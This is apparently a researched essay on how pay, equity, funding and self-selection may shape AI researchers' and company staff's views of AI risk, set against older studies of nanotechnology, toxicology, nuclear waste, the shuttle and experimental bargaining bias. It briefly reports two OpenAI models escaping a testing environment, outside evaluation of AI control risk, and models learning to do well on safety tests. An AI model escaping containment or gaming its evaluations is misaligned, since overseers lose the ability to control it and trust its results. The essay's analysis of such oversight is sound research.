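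Experts were more pessimistic than the public on LEAP's question about harm, but surveys of general attitudes show the opposite. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. The official survey also found that 36% of the public did not expect AI to have any positive effect on people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1% of the researchers.

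The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with American adults shows a similar gap. About 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups nevertheless wanted more regulation.

These results fit together if experts expect AI to do more, both good and bad. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. LEAP's experts also predict much faster progress than the public does. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine and also to cause a disaster by 2050 can be more optimistic than the average citizen about AI overall and more worried about the worst case. Asking only whether experts are more worried than the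 public therefore misses part of how their views differ.

### Universities and companies

In the AI Impacts survey, industry and academic researchers gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction, 5%. If working for a company made researchers play down that risk, the industry estimate should be lower. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about other outcomes, giving an extremely good outcome a median probability of 12.75%, against 10% among academics. Karanam reports that in the UCL survey, similar shares of university and company researchers named existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

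UCL did find differences on other subjects. Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI. They were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Almost none named damage to the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. Their employers' interests might explain why so few named the environment, but not why more of them named hype, since hype helps AI companies raise money.

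There is less evidence about companies than about universities. Industry researchers were the group least likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, and more than three quarters of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Both teams also counted everyone at a company as industry, whether they designed the most advanced models or used AI to sort parcels. A few firms build those models, so their employees could hold quite different views without changing the industry median.

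## AI company staff: pay, resignations and outside assessors

Staff at the few companies that build the most advanced AI models have far more money at stake than Paul Berg, Ron Fouchier or the Brookhaven reviewers did. OpenAI pays its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Its total stock pay equals 46.2% of annual revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies (The Decoder, *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, holds no equity, though his standing depends on the company's success.

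In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of about $11 million each. HODL FM, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that more than 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Those 75 took at least $2.25 billion, leaving an average of roughly $8 million for everyone else. In early 2026, Anthropic arranged a sale of $5 billion to $6 billion for people with at least a year's service, at a valuation of about $350 billion (Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*).

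Shareholders have a reason to hope that the risk is low, because a government that thought it was high might halt the work. A catastrophe would kill shareholders too, so they have no reason to want one.

AI company staff can believe the risk is high and still stay. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% and thinks that quitting would lower it by one in a million. Quitting would barely change her own odds of survival, and she would give up millions of dollars. Across eight billion people, though, that reduction would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so a selfless person might quit. The researcher might also stay because she thinks a less careful replacement would raise the risk. Staying is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't believe their own warnings.

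### When equity depended on silence

Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff another reason to keep quiet. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that they had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. They also could not reveal that they had signed it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an incomplete list of former staff compiled soon afterwards, estimates that over 500 people may have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released from the agreement. Some people on the list had moved into AI policy or safety evaluation, where others relied on them for frank opinions of OpenAI.

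Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company said it would release former staff from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The silence of former OpenAI staff in the years before 2024 is therefore almost worthless as evidence that they were unworried.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment.

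On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He had not seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. He also thought its staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing on.

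Coxon's resignation was a statement against interest, with some qualifications. He still owned OpenAI equity, which would lose value if governments acted on his warning, but he was also rewarded with fame. Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views of his post within days, and complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. In a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he considered current models low-risk; his estimate of more than 10% concerns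 much more capable systems that companies may build later.

Hubinger's figure is at least twice the median in the AI Impacts survey, and it covers only ten years. He gave up less by speaking than Coxon did, since Anthropic tolerates open talk of extinction. But few employers would welcome a senior manager saying that the company has no plan.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Cotra (2026) gives some support for this reply in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents, though these were the companies' own accounts.

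On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio also has an interest in where safety researchers work, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that competes with those companies for them.

### How departures change the average

If people follow Bengio's advice, the companies' staff will look less worried even if nobody changes their mind. In an imaginary company with 1,000 employees, 300 put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 700 put it at 2%, so the mean is 7.4%. If half of the worried group resigns, the mean among the remaining 850 falls to 5.2%. If the company then hires 150 replacements who put the risk at 2%, the mean falls to 4.7%. The median is 2% throughout, so a survey that reported only the median would show no change.

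People worried about AI risk also move between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and it has attracted like-minded researchers since. If a survey found more worry at Anthropic than at OpenAI, that would therefore be weak evidence of how either workplace changes people's opinions.

Vesting rules affect when staff resign. Someone who becomes alarmed in their first month has a financial reason to wait before leaving, and a share sale can make leaving affordable for people who have wanted to go for years. A burst of resignations might therefore result from a payout rather than from new evidence of danger. Coxon's case is informative because he left before the payout.

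### Sincerity, advertising and regulation

Many outsiders doubt that AI companies believe their own warnings. Some suspect the warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful and investors might pay more for it. Others suspect that large companies want regulation their smaller rivals can't afford. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, openly published models.

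People who sincerely believe their warnings should be willing to make sacrifices for them, and should sound at least as worried in private as in public. Coxon and Kokotajlo were willing to make sacrifices. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Coxon as writing that many executives soften their language for the press but express fear privately. That is one person's account, and internal messages would be better evidence. Some warnings are also older than the companies. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and when he had no AI product to sell, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

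If the advertising theory is right, companies will exaggerate what their systems can do. A report that Anthropic published in August 2026 offers a useful test because an outside evaluator read both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. The evaluator calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. A company trying to advertise its systems would surely have rounded up. The public wording fits better with a company that wanted to appear in control.

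Still, judging by Anthropic's valuation, its warnings have not put investors off. Warnings that do a company so little harm can't count for much as statements against its interest, even if its staff believe them.

Companies supporting rules that burden their rivals more than themselves would be evidence for the regulation theory. SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature considered in 2024, spared small developers by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it and argued for federal rules instead, which is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small rivals. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Calls for slowing AI development are more ambiguous, because a rule that slows every company equally also protects whichever is already ahead. Accepting limits before rivals do would be stronger evidence of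 sincerity, and Anthropic did this in September 2026 when it promised to admit outside evaluators whatever other companies decided.

Sincerity seems to best explain most of these warnings when they come from individual employees. A company could have all three motives at once, since its marketing department can benefit from a researcher's sincere fear.

Some insiders think these people are sincere but wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He has long argued that language models lack basic abilities that cats have. His opinion suited Meta, which was giving its models away and would have found that harder under strict rules. Such rules might also have hurt Ng, who had investments in AI start-ups. Both men had a financial interest in the position they argued for, so their denials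 don't have the extra credibility of statements against interest, but this doesn't weaken their technical arguments.

### Who pays for research on AI risk

Outside the companies, much of the money for studying catastrophic risks from AI comes from people who already consider them grave. The largest such donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds this work. An institute that concluded the danger was negligible would struggle to justify a renewed grant from either funder.

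*Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told *Politico* that this drew lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as biased algorithms, to speculative ones. They also pointed to the donors' ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz invested in it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These donors could therefore gain from both Anthropic's success and public concern about AI.

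One reply to the charge of self-interest is that a safety researcher who wanted money would join an AI company, since a non-profit can't match $1.5 million a year in stock. Greed is therefore a poor explanation for working at a non-profit. But this doesn't answer the whole charge, because people also want to keep their jobs and the respect of colleagues who share their beliefs.

Open Philanthropy has also paid for arguments against its own position. In 2023 it awarded $225,000 in a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. One of the two first prizes went to an argument that human evolution is not evidence for a popular disaster scenario, and a second prize went to *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The contest is real evidence of openness, but one prize can't support a career, and a researcher who wanted to spend twenty years showing that AI is safer than people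 fear would still have few places to apply apart from the companies.

The two kinds of funding bias don't cancel out, because they act on different people, and nobody has measured either well enough to subtract one from the other.

### Outsiders with inside access

Outside assessors who can see a company's confidential information but don't share in its profits could help separate the effects of knowledge and financial interest on judgments of risk. Anthropic and OpenAI each began giving such assessors access in October and November 2026.

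Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, starting with a team from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. It also said that, to be independent, evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

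OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of three of the arrangements differ.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can remove | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, employee-like | Non-public information | Its conclusions, and whether they depend on removed evidence |
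| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Two reports, using employees' statements only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the facts independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results on released models only |

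The assessors try to limit their financial dependence on the companies. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Transluce also refuses payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings uncensored. OpenAI's terms were stricter a year earlier, when assessors needed its approval before publishing. It offered to pay all of them, and some declined (OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025).

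Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has a different role because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's programme fell short of it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that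 such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR's first results from Anthropic show how much readers must still take on trust. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Under the older terms that applied, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or deleted any part, but they state that it removed nothing. Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which was based on much deeper access. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and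 to publish its main conclusions about risk.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the judgement of insiders and outsiders who had seen much of the same evidence. METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was more reassuring on the one question where they differed, though a single comparison can't establish a pattern.

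METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and the two organisations' staff are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR's willingness to question the threshold is some evidence that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear, but METR still lacks power.

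Cotra, who used to direct AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, raises a problem that better contracts can't fix, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned in training to do well on existing tests. Financial auditors can apply rules that accountants have refined for generations, while METR and Transluce are still working out what to check. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

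## Do people who build a technology rate it as safer?

People who make a technology, or work for a company that does, usually rate it as safer than people who study or regulate its hazards do. Most of the evidence comes from older technologies. Since the late 1980s, researchers have asked toxicologists, nuclear scientists and nanotechnology experts about the dangers in their fields, and have compared the answers by job or employer. It is harder to say why the ratings differ, and in one famous case the engineers were far more worried than their managers. There are few cases yet in which insiders and outsiders have judged the same AI risk, because AI companies only recently began letting outside assessors in.

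### Nanotechnology

Nanomaterials contain particles, tubes or layers so small (usually under 100 billionths of a metre) that a familiar substance can behave differently. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of 404 American and Canadian experts. Of these, 180 developed nanomaterials, 121 studied their effects on health and the environment, and 103 worked for government bodies that assess or regulate such risks.

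| | Makers | Safety researchers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greatly exceed risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Benefits exceed risks, somewhat or greatly | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Men | 89% | 60% | 65% |
| Physical scientists only | 85% | 14% | 6% |
| Response rate | 16% | 33% | 32% |

Regulators said "don't know" twice as often as makers, but this explains little of the gap between the two groups' views. Among people who gave an opinion, about 69% of makers and 36% of regulators thought the benefits greatly exceeded the risks.

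Makers might also have scored higher because they knew more about the benefits. Beaudrie and colleagues therefore had everyone rate only the risk in 14 situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics, fuel additives and workplaces. The three groups largely agreed on which situations were riskier, but makers gave the lowest ratings and regulators the highest. This gap was smaller than the figures of 61% and 28% suggest. Judging by the averages and spread of the combined ratings, a randomly chosen regulator would rate the risk higher than a randomly chosen maker about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

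The makers were also nearly all men and mostly physical scientists, and both traits are associated with seeing less risk. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* reports a survey of biological and physical scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, in which men saw substantially less danger in nuclear technology than women did. Life scientists saw more danger than physical scientists, and the two effects were additive.

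Gender cannot explain the whole 33-percentage-point gap in the nanotechnology survey. A larger share of the makers were men, but even if every man and no woman had said the benefits greatly exceeded the risks, that difference would have produced a gap of only 24 points.

Discipline is harder to rule out as an explanation. Beaudrie and colleagues used regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding others constant. On its own, a person's group accounted for about 4% of the variation in risk ratings. Once they allowed for gender, education, discipline and type of employer, the effect of group was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the groups differed because of their members' attitudes, not the group distinction itself.

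That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Only about seven of the regulators were purely physical scientists, and about eleven of the makers came purely from the biological, environmental or health sciences. With so few people to compare, it is hard to determine by regression whether makers are confident because they make nanomaterials or because they are chemists and physicists. Working as a regulator could also instill some of the attitudes that Beaudrie and colleagues added later, such as a preference for precaution.

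The makers' low response rate is less of a problem than it looks. Beaudrie and colleagues attribute it to out-of-date addresses, which would have little to do with anyone's opinions. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply, the 61% is too high. But for makers as a whole to match the regulators' 28%, only about 22% of the makers who did not reply could have held this view, compared with 61% of those who replied.

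The survey also provides a version of the test Eric Johnson proposed, comparing what scientists say about their own field with what they say about others. Everyone rated ten other hazards, including nuclear power, pesticides, vaccines and lead paint. The three groups barely differed on these, but makers were less worried than average about nanomaterials and regulators were more worried. A relaxed attitude to technology in general therefore doesn't explain the makers' low ratings well, and something about their relationship to nanomaterials must have mattered.

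Nanomaterial makers agreed more strongly that nanomaterials offer new benefits than that they pose new risks. On a scale from 1 to 4, their agreement averaged 3.50 for the statement that nanomaterials offer benefits ordinary materials cannot, and 2.89 for the matching statement about risks. The regulators' two averages were nearly equal. If small size gives a material new properties, some of them could well be harmful, so the makers' answers look one-sided. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would a career spent measuring useful properties while others study toxicity.

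About 82% of the makers worked at universities, where they had grants and reputations to protect, so any self-interest behind their ratings was mostly not commercial. On average, all three groups considered existing regulation inadequate and favoured a precautionary approach, though the makers held these views least strongly.

### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists who work for different employers have more in common than nanotechnologists and their regulators do, so differences in discipline are less likely to explain any gap in their views. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology that Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published in 1992. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

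The survey asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals means we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the same question to Canadian toxicologists in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and report British toxicologists' answers from 1994 in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996).

| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government | Gap between industry and universities |
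|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% | 27 points |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% | 16 points |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% | 10 points |

Either of the two later gaps could be due to chance. The Canadian survey found a 16-point gap, but between groups of only 37 to 60 people. The British survey had 312 respondents, but its industry and university groups differed by only 10 points. Chance is less likely to explain why all three surveys found a gap in the same direction.

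The industry toxicologists look more biased in their answers to a second question. In Britain, 52% of them agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical is a reliable guide to a human's, compared with 37% of academics. But when the animal test had found cancer, industry staff trusted it less than academics did. The American survey found a similar reversal. This resembles the behavior of the imaginary driller, who filed the reassuring seismic survey but had the alarming one checked.

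However, toxicologists have legitimate reasons to trust a cancer result less. Laboratories give animals very large doses, and 86% of all the British toxicologists agreed that such tests overstate the human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. Agreement also fell among British government toxicologists, who had no products to sell, from 50% on the general question to 35% on the one about cancer.

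Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company and found the same pattern. The managers' views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government, but not those of academics. Academics had less practical experience of assessing chemical risks, so the British pattern may be due more to the kind of work people did than to who profited from it. In the United States, government toxicologists sided with the academics, which fits an explanation based on commercial interest better.

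British academics also saw more danger than industry toxicologists in hazards that had little to do with the chemical industry. They were over 15 percentage points more likely to rate alcohol and suntanning as a moderate or high risk. Chemical companies have no obvious reason to influence their staff's views on suntanning. Women gave higher ratings for nearly every hazard, and they made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry staff. That imbalance alone could produce a 15-point gap only if every woman and no man had rated suntanning as a moderate or high risk. Perhaps industry attracts toxicologists who worry less in general, although the nanotechnology makers showed no such tendency.

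Slovic and colleagues warned that they could not separate the effect of toxicologists' employers from that of their experience, and researchers have since studied the question less. When Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject in *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, they focused on differences between the Swiss public and European risk assessors, and on newer methods that replace animals with cells or computer models. Their comparison does not show whether the gap between industry and university toxicologists has lasted.

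### Nuclear waste

A larger survey gives better evidence that employers matter separately from discipline. Barke and Jenkins-Smith's *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993) analysed the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on environmental risks, especially nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent, a difference in values that more data about waste would not remove.

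Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than did business consultants, federal employees and staff at private research laboratories, so differences in training cannot be the whole explanation. With a thousand respondents, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

The employers' interests fit this pattern fairly well. The federal government was responsible for burying the country's nuclear waste, and state governments feared that it would choose a site in their state. But a university gained nothing in particular if its scientists were worried. Self-selection would also fit the pattern, since people who consider nuclear waste very dangerous may not want to work for an agency that has to dispose of it.

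### Engineers and managers on the space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman found a far wider gap within NASA. He served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose one.

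In the shuttle programme, the people closest to the hardware were the most worried, the opposite of the pattern in nanotechnology. The engineers' jobs also depended on the shuttle, so having a stake in a technology does not always make people call it safe. Managers also had to defend the programme to the politicians who funded it, and Feynman thought they might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep that funding. He said they might instead have sincerely believed their estimate, in which case they were probably not listening to their engineers.

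Unlike the disputes over nanomaterials and animal tests, the shuttle dispute can be checked by counting losses. Only the flights after *Challenger* make a fair test, because the engineers already knew about that loss when they spoke to Feynman. NASA flew 110 more missions and lost one more shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight was right, the chance of any loss in those 110 flights was about 1 in 900. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, the chance was about two in three. NASA had also redesigned the part that destroyed *Challenger*, so the later flights were probably safer than the shuttle the engineers had in mind. One accident can't show that the engineers' figure was exactly right, but it is strong evidence against the managers' figure.

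### Risks that nobody considers

Insiders can also call their work safe without having thought much about it. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) surveyed life scientists at one American research university in early 2022 and analysed 127 responses. Respondents were asked how much harm their laboratory could cause if people there were not careful. Each person answered about one kind of risk, either an accident, deliberate misuse of the laboratory's materials, or the publication of information that others could misuse. Of the 91 people who answered, 71 said "no harm at all" or "a small amount".

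Those answers may well be correct, because almost everyone worked at biosafety level 1, level 2 or enhanced level 2. Four people worked at level 3 and none at level 4. There was also no outside group to compare them with, so the 71 answers cannot show that these scientists underrate their own risks.

The rest of the survey gives some reason for doubt. Greene and colleagues asked respondents how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider the risk, then how often they did so themselves. Pooled across the three kinds of risk, only 17 of 84 people met the standard they had set for a typical colleague. For deliberate misuse, it was 2 of 31. The most common answer among non-faculty respondents was that they never or almost never considered whether someone might misuse their laboratory's materials or results. About 70% had received training on accidents, but only 13% on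 misuse and 7% on dangerous information.

Most respondents thought that career pressures discouraged life scientists from considering risks, and only seven thought that they encouraged it. That suggests incentives have an effect that comparing risk estimates would miss. A scientist with a paper to finish can skip estimating the risk, without persuading herself that it is low, and still answer "a small amount" on a survey.

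About half the people contacted did not respond, and Greene and colleagues think they were probably less interested in safety than those who did. If so, the people contacted pay less attention to safety overall than the results suggest. The survey also covered only one university, and some of its groups were small. Faculty members did better than junior staff, for example, but only 19 of them answered the questions about how often they considered risks.

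### What people believed before they joined

None of these surveys recorded what people thought before they chose their field, so self-selection remains the least tested explanation. Comparing newcomers with veterans is a partial substitute. Seong, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Perception of low dose radiation risks among radiation researchers in Korea*, asked 120 researchers at a conference how strongly they agreed, from 1 (entirely disagree) to 7, that even extremely low doses of radiation might harm their health. Those with less than a year's experience averaged 3.76, and those with at least 11 years averaged 1.60. Adjusting for age, sex, seniority and how often they used radiation made the difference slightly larger.

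Seong and colleagues take this as a sign that education changes how people perceive the risk. But they surveyed everyone only once, and newcomers who found radiation frightening may have moved to other subjects, which would lower the veterans' average perceived risk without changing anyone's mind. Only 20 people had been in the field that long. The veterans were the keenest on more research into low doses, so they hadn't lost interest in the question, but they were also likely to be paid to do that research.

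Philosophy of religion shows how misleading a survey of specialists can be when beliefs affect who joins the field. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 15% of respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, the belief that God exists. Among specialists in philosophy of religion, about 72% did. When the philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had entered the field, many said that their faith had led them to it. If most of the 72% believed before they read the arguments for God, their agreement is little evidence that those arguments are good. It would be more informative to know how many changed their minds, and in which direction.

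Without such data, we can still compare how well the explanations fit particular gaps. Superior knowledge doesn't explain well why nanotechnology makers were confident, because estimating harm to health requires toxicology, and the people who studied toxicology were more worried. But safety researchers and regulators have their own reasons to worry. Research on a hazard attracts more money when people fear the hazard, and a regulator who misses a danger usually gets more blame than one who delays a useful product. The true risk could be lower than all three groups' estimates.

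Training probably explains much of the difference, since life scientists and physical scientists disagreed about nuclear risks regardless of employer. The incentive explanation fits the American toxicologists and the shuttle managers best. But incentives do not always produce a visible gap in risk ratings. AI Impacts found that industry and university researchers gave the same median estimate of extinction risk.

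Makers were more optimistic than regulators in the nanotechnology survey, but a study that followed people from before they specialised could show that working with nanomaterials had made them more cautious. For example, 80% of future makers might have thought as students that the benefits greatly exceeded the risks, with only 61% still thinking so in 2010.

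## What money and personal stakes do to expert judgement

People who make nanomaterials chose that work, so surveys can't show whether the work changed their judgement. Economists and psychologists have avoided this problem by assigning people to sides at random, usually with only a few dollars or part of a course grade at stake.

### A lawsuit with two sides

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate a lawsuit in pairs. The plaintiff, a motorcyclist, wanted $100,000 from the driver of a car after a collision. Everyone read the same 27 pages of evidence. A judge had read them too and awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know this. Each student guessed the award, with a reward for coming close, and then each pair tried to agree on a settlement while their legal fees mounted.

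The students had good reason to guess accurately, because a bad guess lost them the reward and could lead to an expensive dispute. Plaintiffs' guesses still averaged $21,783 more than defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

About half the pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between their guesses was only $4,676, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle. The estimate of the gap is imprecise, and the true figure could be anything from zero to about $17,000, so the exercise clearly helped but may not have removed all the bias. In the group's earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

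Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describes an earlier experiment with the same lawsuit, which tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. Some people learned their side before reading the evidence. Others read the evidence and guessed the award first, then learned their side just before negotiating. Those who knew their side while reading were less likely to settle. The experimenters had expected this because they thought people would find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. One of their statistical analyses favoured no effect at all, so timing may matter less than the original result suggested.

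A role can bias people even when no money or grade depends on it. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied 391 law students who argued an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. More than half of the students who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued for the defendant. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

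*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a similar bias outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The stakes were real, but the negotiators had chosen their sides, so this evidence has the same weakness as the surveys of scientists.

### Auditors and hired advisers

Professional experience does not seem to remove the bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large American accounting firm five ambiguous accounting problems. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company under review, and the other half by an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Auditors with many years of experience answered much like beginners.

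The difference is modest, but the company was imaginary and the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. Their consent form mentioned auditor bias, and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. The auditors also worked out their own figures for each problem. Those figures differed in the same direction, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

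In another experiment, the same researchers tested whether people could put a role aside when they were paid to be accurate. Groups of four negotiated the sale of a company, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers also privately estimated what the company was worth, and earned a bonus if they came close to the value given by a panel of impartial experts, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million.

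The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. They put the resulting gap between the two groups at about $1 million, when it was nearly $8 million.

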